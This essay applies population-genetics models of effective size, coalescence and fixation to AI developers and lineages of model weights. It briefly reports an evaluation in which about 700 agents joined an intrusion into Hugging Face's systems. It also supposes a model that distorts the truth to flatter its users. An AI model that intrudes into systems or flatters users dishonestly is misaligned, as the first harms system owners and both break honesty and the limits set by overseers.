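When individuals have good or bad luck independently, most of it averages out over the thousand members of a deme. But all thousand share any luck that affects the whole deme, so it can average out only over the hundred demes. As $N$ grows, the formula approaches $(n-1)/(F_{ST}V)$, which does not contain $N$.

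Maruyama and Kimura's second term is a special case of this. In each generation a fraction $e$ of the lines contributes nothing and about the same fraction contributes double. Both contributions differ from the mean by one, so $V$ is about $2e$. If the lines are uniform inside, $F_{ST}$ is 1 and the limit is $(n-1)/(2e)$, which is nearly $n/(2e)$.

In the island model, $V$ is 0, the lowest possible value, so Whitlock regards the model as an extreme case and expects most real species to have an effective size below their census size. Whitlock and Barton also concluded from their general formula that dividing a population usually lowers its effective size, although the opposite is true in the island model.

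### Migration and replacement together

When demes both exchange migrants and replace one another, two lineages in different demes coalesce in two steps. They first have to come together in one deme, either because one of them migrated or because one deme refounded the other. For small $m$ and $e$, this happens with probability about $2(m+e)/n$ per generation. The lineages then either reach a common ancestor in that deme or separate again, which restarts the process.

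Taylor and Véber (2008), in *Coalescent processes in subdivided populations subject to recurrent mass extinctions*, call these two phases collecting and scattering. Collecting takes a time proportional to the number of demes. Scattering takes a time that depends on conditions inside the deme, and it is almost instantaneous by comparison if there are enough demes.

The chance that two lineages in one deme find a common ancestor before they separate is close to $F_{ST}$ when there are many demes. Pairs that separate take roughly as long to coalesce as two individuals from the population at large, while the other pairs take almost no time. $T_w/T$ is therefore about the share of pairs that separate, and $F_{ST}$, which is $1 - T_w/T$, is the share that do not. On average the lineages have to come together $1/F_{ST}$ times before they coalesce, with a wait of $n/(2(m+e))$ generations each time,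 so

$$N_e \approx \frac{n}{2(m+e)F_{ST}}.$$

For $F_{ST}$ itself, let $\varphi$ be the probability that two founders of a deme come from the same source deme. With many demes it is 0 in the migrant pool model and 1 in the propagule pool model. Two lineages in one deme coalesce if they have the same parent, at rate $1/N$, or if they go back to the same founder, at rate $e/k$. They separate if one of them migrates, at rate $2m$, or if they go back to founders from different demes, at rate $e(1-1/k)(1-\varphi)$. Hence

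$$F_{ST} \approx \frac{\frac{1}{N} + \frac{e}{k}}{\frac{1}{N} + \frac{e}{k} + 2m + e\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)(1-\varphi)}.$$

Without replacement, the two formulas together give $N_e = nN + n/(2m)$, the island model's result for many demes.

Slatkin's equations omit the possibility that two lineages from different demes, when they trace back to the same deme, have the same parent there and coalesce at once. A correction published in 2003 pointed out this omission, which does not affect $F_{ST}$ and has a modest effect on $N_e$. In a later version of Slatkin's equations, the largest errors in $N_e$ were factors of about 1.5 to 2.2, and they occurred only with high migration and the replacement of at least a quarter of all demes per generation.

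According to the correction, one of the expressions that Whitlock and Barton derived for Slatkin's models has a more serious problem. Part of it should depend on the number of founders but doesn't, probably because the derivation began from a relation that does not hold in those models. The expression can overestimate $N_e$ by a factor of 100 or more when founders come from a single deme and replacement is much more common than migration. A companion expression for the migrant pool is right only if there are very many founders. Whitlock and Barton's short approximation above conflicts with their longer expressions, but it holds for small $m$ and $e$.

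The table shows what this implies for 100 demes with $m = 0.01$ and, where there is replacement, $e = 0.05$. It compares demes of a hundred members with demes of a million.

| Founders of each new deme | $F_{ST}$, $N = 100$ | $N_e$, $N = 100$ | $F_{ST}$, $N = 1{,}000{,}000$ | $N_e$, $N = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 0.33 | 15,000 | 0.00005 | 100 million |
| 10, from the whole population | 0.19 | 4,440 | 0.07 | 11,660 |
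| 10, from one deme | 0.43 | 1,940 | 0.20 | 4,170 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1,110 | 0.71 | 1,170 |

If demes are never replaced, the larger demes have an effective size several thousand times that of the smaller ones. If a single founder restarts each deme that dies, the effective sizes differ by only about 5%, even though the larger demes have a census size 10,000 times larger.

The demes of 100 also show that a high $F_{ST}$ does not imply a large effective size. When ten founders from one deme refound each empty site, $F_{ST}$ rises from 0.33 to 0.43, but $N_e$ falls to about an eighth of what it was. Putting $F_{ST}$ alone into Wright's formula would wrongly suggest that $N_e$ had risen.

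### Simultaneous deaths and permanent losses

These formulas assume that demes die independently and that each is refounded from its own source. Taylor and Véber consider disasters that strike many demes at once, such as a hurricane that floods a chain of small islands. Colonists from a single surviving deme then refill all the empty sites.

When demes die together and are refounded from one source, two lineages can reach a common ancestor much sooner, even if the average deme dies no more often than before. Take 100 demes, each replaced with probability $e = 0.05$ per generation. If they die independently, two lineages in different demes come together with probability of about 0.001 per generation, so the average wait is around 1,000 generations. Suppose instead that a disaster strikes at random in one generation out of ten and kills each deme with probability one half, which keeps the replacement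 rate per deme at 0.05. In each disaster, there is a 25% chance that both lineages are in demes that died, in which case both trace back to the same source. There is another 1% chance that one deme died and the other was the source. The average wait falls to about 38 generations.

In the ordinary theory, a family tree traced backward loses one branch at a time, as pairs of lineages merge. A mass refounding from one source can instead collapse a large part of the tree into a few branches at once. Taylor and Véber show that the exact pattern depends on deme size and migration, since some lineages may leave the source deme before they coalesce. A single $N_e$ describes such a population poorly because diversity may hold steady for a long time and then mostly vanish in one event.

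Taylor and Véber admit they have no biological mechanism that would restrict recolonization to so few sources, and say a realistic one seems hard to formulate. A mechanism is easier to imagine for AI developers, because any number of them can download the same open weights in the same month.

Some demes die and are never refounded. Kurland, Ryman and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Effects of subpopulation extinction on effective size (Ne) of metapopulations*, with Baltic salmon in mind. Atlantic salmon once spawned in about 100 rivers around the Baltic Sea, and around 30 natural populations remain. Kurland and colleagues removed half of the demes from model populations and found that effective size falls more when the demes are less connected or when migrants reach only neighboring demes.

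The coalescence times for migration alone lead to the same conclusion. With ten demes of 100 and $m = 0.01$, permanently removing five eventually lowers $N_e$ from 1,405 to 660, a loss of 53%, if migrants can go anywhere. If the demes form a ring and the survivors close the gap, $N_e$ falls from 1,825 to 700, a loss of 62%. The ring of ten had the larger effective size because lineages on opposite sides took so long to meet, and demes in a ring of five are never that far apart.

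### Why isolation and turnover have opposite effects

In the island model, eight nearly isolated demes of 100, with a migration rate of 0.0001, had an effective size of 31,425, far above their census size. Extinction and refounding lower the effective size, often to far below the census size.

Both results come from the same calculation. The isolated demes keep their separate variants for tens of thousands of generations only because nothing else removes those variants. If 5% of the demes die each generation and a single founder starts each new one, the effective size falls from 31,425 to about 78. This is because replacements can also bring together lineages from different demes, and they are 500 times as common as migrants. Cutting migration further would hardly change the effective size, which now depends mainly on the wait for a replacement.

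Deme size also matters less under replacement than under migration. In the island model, two members of a deme have a common ancestor $nN$ generations back on average, and that average depends on the few pairs whose lineages separate for a very long time. Replacement from a single deme brings lineages together but never separates them. Without migrants, two members of a deme therefore have a common ancestor only $\tilde N$ generations back on average, and founder bottlenecks keep $\tilde N$ below $k/e$.

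The number of individuals per deme therefore matters only while it is small compared with $k/e$. With one founder and $e = 0.05$, $k/e$ is 20. When demes are large, even much rarer turnover greatly reduces $N_e$. In the table's population of 100 million, with one founder per new deme, $N_e$ falls to about 1 million if each deme dies on average once in 10,000 generations. If each dies on average once in a million generations, $N_e$ is still only half what it would be if demes never died.

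## Applying the formulas to AI developers

The obvious way to apply these formulas to AI is to let $N$ be the number of copies each developer runs. With eight developers running ten million copies each, Wright's formula gives an effective size of at least $nN$, or 80 million, and low migration raises it further. If only one copy in a hundred million had a parent at another developer, the latest common ancestor of two random copies would be 386 million releases back on average, which is almost 100 million years at one release every three months.

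The term $1/N$ is a mistake here because it applies only when copies get their parents independently. In a release, all ten million new copies start from one file, as if a single founder restarted the whole deme. So $k = 1$, and the effective size $\tilde N$ of a developer's line is also 1.

Lo and Zhao report that in September 2026 OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If all of them ran the same model, they counted as one individual for purposes of inheritance.

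With one file per developer, $F_{ST}$ is 1 for any trait in which developers differ. Wright's formula for $N_e$ then fails because it divides by $1 - F_{ST}$, which is now zero. Migration also becomes the same as replacement, because a deme with only one hereditary member has lost its old lineage if that member's parent lived elsewhere. This leaves the case Maruyama and Kimura analyzed, in which lines exchange no migrants but sometimes replace one another.

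A developer may run several models at once, such as a large one and a cheap one. How much this adds to the effective size depends on which models their successors come from. If the developer derives all its new models from one flagship, the effective size within the developer stays at 1. If it has three models and picks one at random as the parent of each successor, the effective size within the developer is 3. If it maintains three lines that never draw on one another, each line behaves like a separate deme, so eight such developers count as 24 demes.

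### How far back two developers share an ancestor

Suppose that at each release, a developer has a chance $e$ of dropping its own lineage and starting from the current model of another developer, picked at random. As with Maruyama and Kimura's lines, the average wait until two developers' lineages meet is

$$T_b \approx \frac{n-1}{2e}.$$

The table shows examples for eight developers of equal size, each running one model. The replacement rates are assumed, and the times in years are based on one release every three months to a year.

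| Replacement rate $e$ | Releases back to an ancestor of two developers | In years | Releases back to an ancestor of all eight | $N_e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 175 | 44–175 | 306 | 154 |
| 0.1 | 35 | 9–35 | 61 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 2–7 | 12 | 7 |

Tracing all eight back to one ancestor takes less than twice as long as tracing two, because lineages merge quickly while there are many of them. Most of the total time is spent waiting for the last two to merge.

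$N_e$ is slightly lower than the figure for two developers because two random copies sometimes belong to the same developer and so share an ancestor at the latest release. Running more models changes these figures much only if the models have separate ancestries. At $e = 0.1$, three models per developer that serve as one another's parents would raise $N_e$ from 32 to 34. Three permanently separate lines per developer would raise it to 111, assuming that any line can replace any other.

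The formula for two developers works best if developers release their models at different times. If they all released models on the same day, two of them could swap lineages without creating a common ancestor. At $e = 0.5$, the average wait for a common ancestor would then be 9.8 releases instead of 7. Real releases are spread over the year, so the simple formula is probably more accurate.

### What growth in copies changes

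The number of copies is growing very fast, but it does not appear in the formula. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth in the capacity to run AI agents with 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity. If the number of copies at each of the eight developers grew 4.6-fold a year for three years, ten million copies would become almost a billion. At $e = 0.1$, two developers would still share an ancestor 35 releases back.

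TechNode's *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) describes a forecast in which the number of active agents in China could grow from 4.95 million in 2026 to 197 million by 2030, about a 40-fold increase. This growth would raise the effective population size only if it brought in new lineages or made replacement rarer.

More copies do get more work done. Li and Bye calculate that agents using the most capable models on chips produced through 2027 could work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees.

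Relative numbers do have some effect on $N_e$, because a developer with more copies is more likely to supply both members of a random pair. If $x_i$ is developer $i$'s share of all copies, then

$$N_e \approx 1 + \left(1 - \sum_i x_i^2\right)\frac{n-1}{2e}.$$

With equal shares and $e = 0.1$, this gives the 32 in the table. If one developer runs half of all copies and the other seven split the rest equally, $N_e$ falls to 26. If that developer runs 90%, $N_e$ falls to about 8. Growth that leaves the shares unchanged doesn't affect $N_e$.

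This is also why Lo and Zhao can reasonably count running instances in their model of coevolution. They ask which lineages grow fastest, and a lineage that adds copies while the others don't becomes a larger share of the population. The extra copies can make that lineage dominant, but they don't increase the number of lineages.

Copies may also increase the supply of new variants. A larger biological population produces more mutations, even if its effective size is small. Similarly, a developer running more agents can try more ideas, some of which may end up in the next model. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies agents that generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. More variants always speed up adaptation, but with strongly diminishing returns. In the most favorable case, the gain grows with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going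 from 10,000 to 10 million variants would increase the gain by only about 75%. For harder problems, the gain approaches a ceiling.

### When everyone copies one leader

Random copying simplifies the mathematics but is not very plausible, since a developer that adopts someone else's model will want a good one. At the opposite extreme, seven followers copy only one leader, which never copies anyone. At each release, a follower has a 10% chance of replacing its own lineage with the leader's current model.

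Trace two followers back. One of their lineages enters the leader's line after $1/(2e)$ releases on average, which is 5. The other needs another $1/e$, or 10. The leader has only one file at a time, so the lineages meet as soon as both are there. Two followers therefore share an ancestor about

$$\frac{1}{2e} + \frac{1}{e} = \frac{1.5}{e}$$

releases back, or 15 in this illustration. A follower and the leader share one about 10 releases back. There are 21 pairs of followers and 7 pairs that include the leader, so the average over all pairs is about 14, compared with 35 under random copying.

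Adding followers barely moves the average common ancestor further back. With 80 developers, it would be 395 releases back under random copying, but with a single leader it is still only 15. The followers also pick up the leader's habits without knowing it. After 20 releases, 88% of them have restarted from one of the leader's models at least once. A customer who uses one follower's model to check another's may therefore get a much less independent check than they would expect from two separate companies.

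A second leader makes a much bigger difference. Suppose two leaders never copy each other, and followers choose between them at random. Followers still lose their own variants, but the two leaders keep theirs, so total diversity $H$ settles at about 0.5 instead of falling to 0. Some pairs of lineages never reach a common ancestor, so $N_e$ is infinite, as with completely isolated demes.

The leader in this sense need not have the best model, because others can adopt only the weights they can get. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the top open-weight model for cyber capabilities, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind the best closed models. A developer of open weights could therefore found many lineages while trailing in capability, and the developer of the best closed model might found none but still influence everyone through its outputs and methods.

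### Weights, data and techniques

Developers can inherit from one another in at least three ways. One is to adopt another developer's weights. This is a full replacement, so the chance $e$ applies to every trait the weights carry, including habits that nobody noticed.

A model trained on text from another developer's model picks up only some of that model's facts, style or mistakes, but the text can matter even if it is a tiny share of the training data. Gilestro cites a finding that about 250 documents can install a rare behavior in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models see twenty times as much data. Gilestro compares this to the rule of one migrant per generation, since both effects depend on the number of arrivals rather than their share.

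Techniques can spread between laboratories without any weights or model-written text. Dalla Riva gives three examples: attention, which lets a model relate different parts of its input; mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each input; and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A developer can adopt any of these without changing the rest of its model's ancestry.

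Each trait therefore has its own rate of arrival from other developers, and its own $N_e$. If data or techniques bring in a trait with probability $d$ per release, in addition to the chance $e$ that it arrives with adopted weights, then its lineages in two developers meet about

$$\frac{n-1}{2(e+d)}$$

releases back, provided both chances are small or releases are staggered. Here is an illustration with eight developers, who all adopt weights at the same rate:

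| How the trait travels | $e$ | $d$ | Releases back to a common ancestor | $N_e$ for the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only with weights | 0.02 | 0 | 175 | 154 |
| Also through model-written data | 0.02 | 0.08 | 35 | 32 |
| Also as a published technique | 0.02 | 0.48 | 7 | 7 |

The same eight developers could thus have an effective size of 154 for an odd habit hidden in their models' weights and 7 for a popular training method, so averaging the two numbers would give the wrong size for both.

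A developer may train its next model from random numbers rather than from existing weights, which ends even its own line of weights. The new model loses peculiarities that came from the old starting point but inherits other traits through data and techniques. A low rate of weight adoption therefore doesn't prove that a developer's own traits last long.

### Designed changes can produce the same result twice

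Developers design many of the changes to their models, whereas natural mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful. The formula for common ancestors still applies, because it depends only on who copied whom, but designed changes weaken the connection between ancestry and similarity.

If each developer redesigns a trait with probability $u$ per release, the chance that neither of two lines has done so since their common ancestor is

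$$\frac{1}{1 + u(n-1)/e}.$$

With $n = 8$ and $u = e = 0.1$, this is 12.5%, which is how often two developers would match if every redesign were unique. If two independent redesigns instead have a 50% chance of coming out the same, perhaps because there is one obvious solution, two developers match 56% of the time. Someone who knew $u$ and assumed every match was inherited would conclude that $e$ was 0.9 and that two developers shared an ancestor 4 releases back, rather than the true 35.

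Automated search could make such coincidences more common. In Lo and Zhao's model of self-directed adaptation, agents improve according to an evaluation that may differ from what their developers want. If the evaluation has the wrong target, generating more variants only makes the agents converge on that target faster. Eight developers that optimized for the same flawed benchmark could end up with the same flaw, even if none copied another.

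### Everyone reads the same web

Developers also train their models on much of the same public text. This resembles the population genetics model in which many islands receive migrants from one large mainland. Two models can acquire the same habit from the same text without either learning it from the other.

Gilestro gives the mathematics for a model that learns from its predecessor's output plus some real data. If each generation sees $r$ fresh real examples among many more generated ones, the model's diversity settles at about

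$$\frac{2r}{2r+1}$$

of the diversity of the real data. One real example per generation keeps two thirds of it, and ten keep 95%, however much generated text there is. The missing share is $1/(2r+1)$, which is Wright's formula for $F_{ST}$ with $r$ in place of $Nm$. So the island formula survives here, but the diversity it measures is the range of things that one model knows.

To find the effect on differences between developers, we can use the leader case and treat the web as a leader that is never replaced. If a developer relearns a habit from web text with probability $w$ per release, the lineages of that habit in two developers both lead back to the web after about $1.5/w$ releases. For basic grammar or well-known facts, $w$ may be close to 1, so the wait is a release or two. If nearly all the web text has the same variant of the habit, the two models will probably then agree, but if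 it contains many variants, they may pick up different ones.

This shared influence affects only some traits. Gilestro simulated 1,000 items of knowledge in ten topics. When all the real data concerned one topic, about half of that topic's rare items survived, but when the same amount was spread over all ten, only 7% did. Public text may not correct a habit that developers pass on through private, model-written training data. For that habit, the formula without a common source still fits better.

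### A model can have several parents

A developer may train a model on the outputs of several other models, or merge models by averaging their weights. The new model then has more than one parent, as humans do. With two parents per release, a model can have eight ancestors three releases back, as many as there are developers in the illustration. Almost any two models would have a common ancestor within a few releases, but we could infer little from this about any particular trait.

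If a trait comes whole from one parent, the formula for common ancestors still applies to that trait. The replacement rate is then the chance that the trait came from another developer, regardless of where the rest of the model came from. Biologists treat genes in sexual species the same way, because each copy of a gene comes from one parent even though the animal has two.

Gilestro compares a child that learns from one randomly chosen parent with a child that learns from the average of several. With ten parents, averaging makes a rare item of knowledge about ten times as likely to be in the mix but only a tenth as common there, so its chance of survival stays the same. The haploid formulas are therefore still a fair guide to the loss of rare items. Common items are safer under averaging, so the formulas overstate their loss.

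A developer can do better by testing the parents and keeping the strongest contribution of each. In Gilestro's inheritance model, every additional parent then helps preserve rare items. But this requires a test for what is worth keeping, so it wouldn't protect a habit that nobody had noticed.

### Customized copies and copies with memory

Lo and Zhao mention a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI with about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. If all 1,200 ran from the same file, the difference between the 700 and the rest was not inherited. A release based on that file would carry the same tendencies regardless of which group one examined.

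Instructions and notes do not change a model's weights, and Dalla Riva points out that a prompt can only select among the responses those weights already allow. If a model cannot distinguish two situations under any prompt, better notes won't help. This is almost true by definition, but it explains why prompting alone leaves $\tilde N$ at 1.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a developer with a million customized versions could have a lot of variation among them, and $F_{ST}$ would fall below 1. But the long-run effective size depends on which versions leave descendants. If customers start again from the developer's new base model after each release, the old customized versions leave none. Any two of the new versions share an ancestor at the latest release, so the formula for one line per developer still holds.

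Memory that survives a release is the most serious exception. Suppose ten million users each have a file of notes that passes from one model to its successor. The traits in those notes don't go through the bottleneck of a single weights file. If nobody copies anyone else's notes, the files form ten million separate lines, which chance will not reduce to one. For such traits, the naive count is a better starting point than the number of developers.

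The advantage would shrink if many users adopted the same popular set of notes, or if the developer replaced everyone's notes with a common version. The replacement formula would then apply to the notes, with each set counted as a line. The new model might also interpret old notes differently, so preserving the text wouldn't guarantee the same behavior.

### Few developers and changing rates

Averages are a poor guide when there are only eight developers. With a mean of 35 releases, about one pair in ten would share an ancestor less than 4 releases back, and for another one in ten the shared ancestor would be more than 80 releases back. A few chance decisions to adopt a model could therefore greatly affect the whole industry.

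The history of the industry is also short compared with some of these times. Two developers that started independently share no ancestor in their weights until one copies the other, directly or through a third. After 20 releases at $e = 0.1$, the chance that they share one is 44%. At $e = 0.02$ it is 11%, and at $e = 0.5$ it is 95%. The more useful prediction is therefore how much of the original diversity remains after $t$ releases:

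$$H_t = H_0\left(1 - \frac{2e}{n-1}\right)^t.$$

If eight equal developers begin with eight different variants, $H$ starts at 0.875. At $e = 0.1$, its expected value falls to 0.49 after 20 releases, which is about the value for two equally common variants (0.5).

If $e$ changes, the calculation can use a different factor for each release. Suppose 20 quiet releases at $e = 0.02$ are followed by five at $e = 0.5$, perhaps because someone publishes unusually good weights. The chance that two developers share an ancestor rises from 11% to 59% over the last five releases.

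The number of developers can also change, and new companies don't necessarily bring new lineages. If eight newcomers all build on the weights of existing developers, $n$ doubles from 8 to 16. At $e = 0.1$, the formula for two developers then gives 75 releases instead of 35. That figure would be right only after a long time, because the newcomers share recent ancestors with the developers whose weights they took.

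Simultaneous adoption has the opposite effect. If four of eight developers switch to the open weights of a fifth in the same round of releases, ten of the 28 pairs of developers (36%) immediately share a common ancestor, compared with about 3% in an ordinary round at $e = 0.1$. The formula assumes independent replacements, so it fails in such a round and the pairs have to be counted directly.

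## Which traits spread in a divided population

Effective size describes how long chance alone takes to remove variation. But many traits affect how often their carriers reproduce. If carriers leave $1+s$ successors for every one that others leave, the trait has a selective advantage of $s$.

Even useful variants usually disappear. Suppose one carrier appears in a very large population, and each carrier leaves a random number of offspring that follows a Poisson distribution with mean $1+s$. Let $P$ be the chance that the carrier's line survives for good. The line dies out only if the lines of all its offspring do, which has probability $\exp(-(1+s)P)$. Therefore

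$$P = 1 - \exp(-(1+s)P),$$

and for small $s$ the solution is close to $2s$. A variant with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of fixation, which means that it spreads until no other variant remains. The geneticist R. A. Fisher gave this result in 1930.

In 1962 Motoo Kimura extended it to populations of any size. In haploid form, a variant with frequency $p$ in a population of $N$ reaches fixation with probability

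$$\frac{1-\exp(-2Nsp)}{1-\exp(-2Ns)}.$$

*Adaptive fixations* (University of Utah, 2024) stresses that population size and advantage appear only as a product. In a population of a million, a variant with a 1% advantage and a single carrier has a 2% chance of fixation, which is 20,000 times its chance without the advantage. In a population of 10, the same advantage raises the chance only from 10% to 10.9%.

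### Migration leaves the chance unchanged

Takeo Maruyama showed in 1970 that dividing a population into demes doesn't change a variant's chance of fixation, as long as migration is symmetric enough that it doesn't change the variant's overall frequency. Isolation between demes therefore doesn't make selection more effective under this condition, even though it raises $N_e$.

Cherry and Wakeley (2003) show in *A diffusion approximation for selection and drift in a subdivided population* that Wright's island population behaves like an unstructured population that is larger than the real one but in which the variant has a smaller advantage. The effective advantage $s_e$ falls by the same factor that the effective size $N_e$ rises, so their product stays the same.

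Selection, like drift, can't change anything in a deme that has become uniform. It acts only on the share $1 - F_{ST}$ of the variation that lies within demes, so

$$N_e s_e = \frac{nN}{1-F_{ST}} \times s(1-F_{ST}) = nNs.$$

In the eight demes of 100 with a migration rate of 0.0001, $N_e$ is 39 times the census size, so a variant with an advantage of 0.1% spreads as if its advantage were about 0.0025%. A single carrier still has a 0.25% chance of fixation, the same as in a mixed population of 800, but the variant takes far longer to spread.

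### Replacement makes selection weaker

Barton (1993), in *The probability of fixation of a favoured allele in a subdivided population*, showed that the result no longer holds when demes die out at random and colonists refound them. In the simplest case, a single founder starts each new deme, and migration and extinction are so rare that demes are usually uniform.

The variant first has to take over the deme where it arose. Its chance of doing so is $2s/(1-\exp(-S))$, where $S = 2Ns$ measures how strong selection is compared with drift inside a deme. It then has to spread from deme to deme. Migrants from a deme full of carriers take over other demes at rate $Sm/(1-\exp(-S))$, while migrants without the variant take that deme back at rate $Sm/(\exp(S)-1)$. The first rate is larger by $Sm$.

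Refounding adds $e$ to both rates, because a carrier deme is as likely to die as any other and as likely to supply a founder. The variant's lead stays at $Sm$, but there is more random turnover around it. Its chance of getting from one deme to all of them is 1 minus the ratio of losses to gains, and multiplying this by the chance of taking over the first deme gives

$$P = \frac{2s}{1 + \dfrac{e}{m}\cdot\dfrac{1-\exp(-S)}{S}}.$$

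If the founders come from many demes instead, carriers and non-carriers compete while they fill the empty site, so selection acts again during refounding. The table shows how much of the usual fixation probability, $2s$, remains under Barton's formulas, assuming a variant with a 1% advantage.

| Deme size | $S$ | Replacement rate | One founder | Founders from many demes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | $e = m$ | 0.61 | 0.79 |
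| 50 | 1 | $e = 10m$ | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 10 | $e = m$ | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 10 | $e = 10m$ | 0.50 | 0.91 |

When founders come from many demes, a beneficial variant's chance of spreading through the whole population never falls below half of $2s$, however common extinction is. With one founder, the chance can fall almost to zero, and it falls most for variants with small advantages. When $S$ is large but $e/m$ is much larger, the chance is proportional to $s^2$, so a variant with half the advantage has a quarter of the chance.

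Frequent turnover does further damage. For weak selection and one founder, Barton's result in haploid form is

$$P = \frac{2s}{(1+Ne)(1+e/m)}.$$

For example, with demes of 1,000 and $e = m = 0.01$, the chance is only 1/22 of its usual value, even though replacement is no more common than migration.

In 2003 Whitlock gave a general formula for weakly favored variants:

$$P = 2s(1-F_{ST})\frac{N_e}{N_{total}},$$

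where $N_{total}$ is the census size. Without replacement, $N_e$ is $N_{total}/(1-F_{ST})$ and the formula gives Maruyama's $2s$. For the earlier example of 100 demes of 100, with $m = 0.01$, $e = 0.05$ and one founder, $F_{ST}$ is 0.75 and $N_e$ is 1,110. The variant then has 2.8% of its usual chance, in agreement with Barton's formula for weak selection. With ten founders from the whole population it has 36%. That is below Barton's minimum of one half because Barton assumed enough colonists to fill the deme at once.

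In the one-founder case, $N_e$ is 11% of the census, but the variant's chance of fixation falls to 2.8% of normal, so $N_e$ alone would be misleading. *Selection in a Subdivided Population With Local Extinction and Recolonization* describes this loss as a fall in the product $N_e s_e$, and its simulations agree well with the theory. A smaller product also makes harmful variants more likely to reach fixation.

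### Unequal flows between demes

Maruyama's result also fails when some demes send out more migrants than they take in. *Frequent asymmetric migrations suppress natural selection in spatially structured populations* (Abbara and Bitbol, 2023) models demes that alternate between growth and dilution, when samples move between demes, as in many laboratory experiments with microbes. With frequent migration, a useful mutant that starts in a random deme is never more likely to take over than it would be in a mixed population. Its chance is the same only if every deme's inflow matches its outflow, and it falls as the mismatch grows.

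A mutant's chances also depend on where it starts. In simulations with five demes of 1,000, mutants that started in a deme that sent out more migrants than it received were more likely to take over than mutants in a mixed population. Mutants that started elsewhere did worse, enough to bring the average below that of a mixed population. Abbara and Bitbol found that uneven migration can strengthen selection, but only when migration is rare and advantages are very small.

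In the extreme case, one of eight large demes sends migrants to the others and accepts none. A useful variant that arises in this source deme still has a chance of $2s$ of spreading to the whole population, but one that arises anywhere else has no chance, so the average across the eight demes is $2s/8$. In an industry where everyone builds on one leader's models, a better safety practice that arises at a follower would likewise have no chance of spreading to the whole industry unless the leader chose to adopt it.

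### Eight lineages in competition

Whitlock's formula puts a trait's chance of spreading among developers at 0, because $F_{ST}$ is 1 when each developer runs copies of a single file. These copies don't compete with one another in the evolutionary sense, so selection acts only when developers choose whose work to build on.

The Moran model, in which one individual at a time replaces another, suits this situation. Suppose $i$ of $n$ developers have models with some trait. At each step, a random developer drops its lineage and adopts a model from the group. It is $r$ times as likely to pick any given model with the trait as any given model without it, where $r = 1+s$. The number of developers with the trait rises with probability proportional to $ri(n-i)$ and falls with probability proportional to $i(n-i)$. A rise is therefore $r$ times as likely as a fall, whatever $i$ is.

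Let $P_i$ be the chance that the trait takes over from $i$ developers. The constant ratio implies that each further developer adds $1/r$ times as much to this chance as the one before. The $n$ additions, from $P_0 = 0$ to $P_n = 1$, must sum to 1, which gives

$$P_1 = \frac{1-1/r}{1-1/r^n}.$$

*Impact of complex spatial population structure on early and long-term adaptation* (Servajean, Alexandre and Bitbol, 2024) uses this formula for individuals within a deme, but it works equally well for whole lineages. The table gives its results for a trait that starts at one developer, with assumed values of $r$.

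| $r$ | Chance of taking over, 8 lineages | Chance of taking over, 80 lineages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 8.4% | 0.002% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 1.25% |
| 1.1 | 17% | 9.1% |
| 1.5 | 35% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 80% |

A trait with a 10% advantage is about seven times as likely as a neutral trait to take over among 80 lineages, but only 1.4 times as likely among eight. A trait with a 10% disadvantage almost never takes over among 80 lineages, but does so about one time in 12 among eight.

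Running more copies does not help an advantageous trait spread, although larger demes would in nature. *Evolution of cooperation in deme-structured populations on graphs* (Moawad, Abbara and Bitbol, 2023) applies the same formula to whole demes when migration is rare. In this case, $r$ is the chance that a migrant with the trait takes over a deme without it, divided by the chance of the reverse. In a deme of 100 independent individuals, a 1% advantage makes $r$ about 7.2, because carriers compete with non-carriers over many generations before one side wins. A trait that fills one of eight such demes then has an 86% chance of filling all of them. If each deme is one file, and the trait makes developers 1% more likely to copy it, the chance is 12.9%.

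Suppose seven developers have honest models and the eighth has one that slightly distorts the truth to please its users. The flattering model replaces the honest ones 17% of the time if others are 10% more likely to build on it, and 8.7% of the time if they are 10% more likely to build on an honest one. If rare changes keep introducing both kinds of model equally often, a 10% preference for honesty would keep the industry uniformly honest about 66% of the time and uniformly dishonest 34% of the time, ignoring periods when both kinds exist. With 80 developers instead of eight, it would be honest over 99.9% of the time.

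The same arithmetic applies to cost. If a safety measure makes a model more expensive, so that others are 10% less likely to build on that model, the measure's chance of spreading from one developer to all eight falls from 12.5% to 8.4%. This penalty is real, but with so few lineages chance matters more, so small differences in safety, cost or honesty are a poor guide to which model's descendants will survive.

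Some safety practices benefit others more than the developer that pays for them. Moawad and colleagues studied a biological version, in which cooperators give up some fitness to help other members of their deme. When migration was rare and flows between demes were balanced, a cooperator was always less likely to take over than a neutral mutant, because it loses to defectors in its own deme before the demes can compete. The model also assumes that cooperative demes send out no more migrants than other demes. Developers differ on both points. A deme with one file has no internal defectors, and customers may reward a developer for an honest model. But if the benefits go mostly to people who have no say in which models developers copy, $r$ is still below 1.

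### Large advantages and deliberate copying

Chance generally matters less for traits that developers can see and measure, because their advantages are often much larger than 10% and developers copy good ideas on purpose. At $r = 5$ a trait takes over in four out of five cases, and if everyone switches to the best model as soon as it appears, chance hardly matters.

A small lead in quality can also produce a large $r$, since $r$ measures how often others copy a model, and they may strongly prefer the best one. For example, if the odds of copying rise with the seventh power of quality, a model that is 10% better has an $r$ of 1.95 and a 49% chance of taking over. In biology, Barton notes that when selection is weak, it makes almost no difference if demes send out colonists in proportion to their fitness. Selection between demes becomes important only if fitter demes contribute far more than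 their proportional share.

Deliberate copying can make matters worse for traits that nobody measures, because they are copied along with the weights. Suppose one of eight models has an unusually good habit that is unrelated to capability. If all the developers restart from the most capable model, the habit survives only if that model had it, a 12.5% chance. A mild preference for the habit among developers would have had no time to spread it. Biologists call this hitchhiking, and Barton points out that it reduces the contribution of weakly favored genes much as random extinction does.

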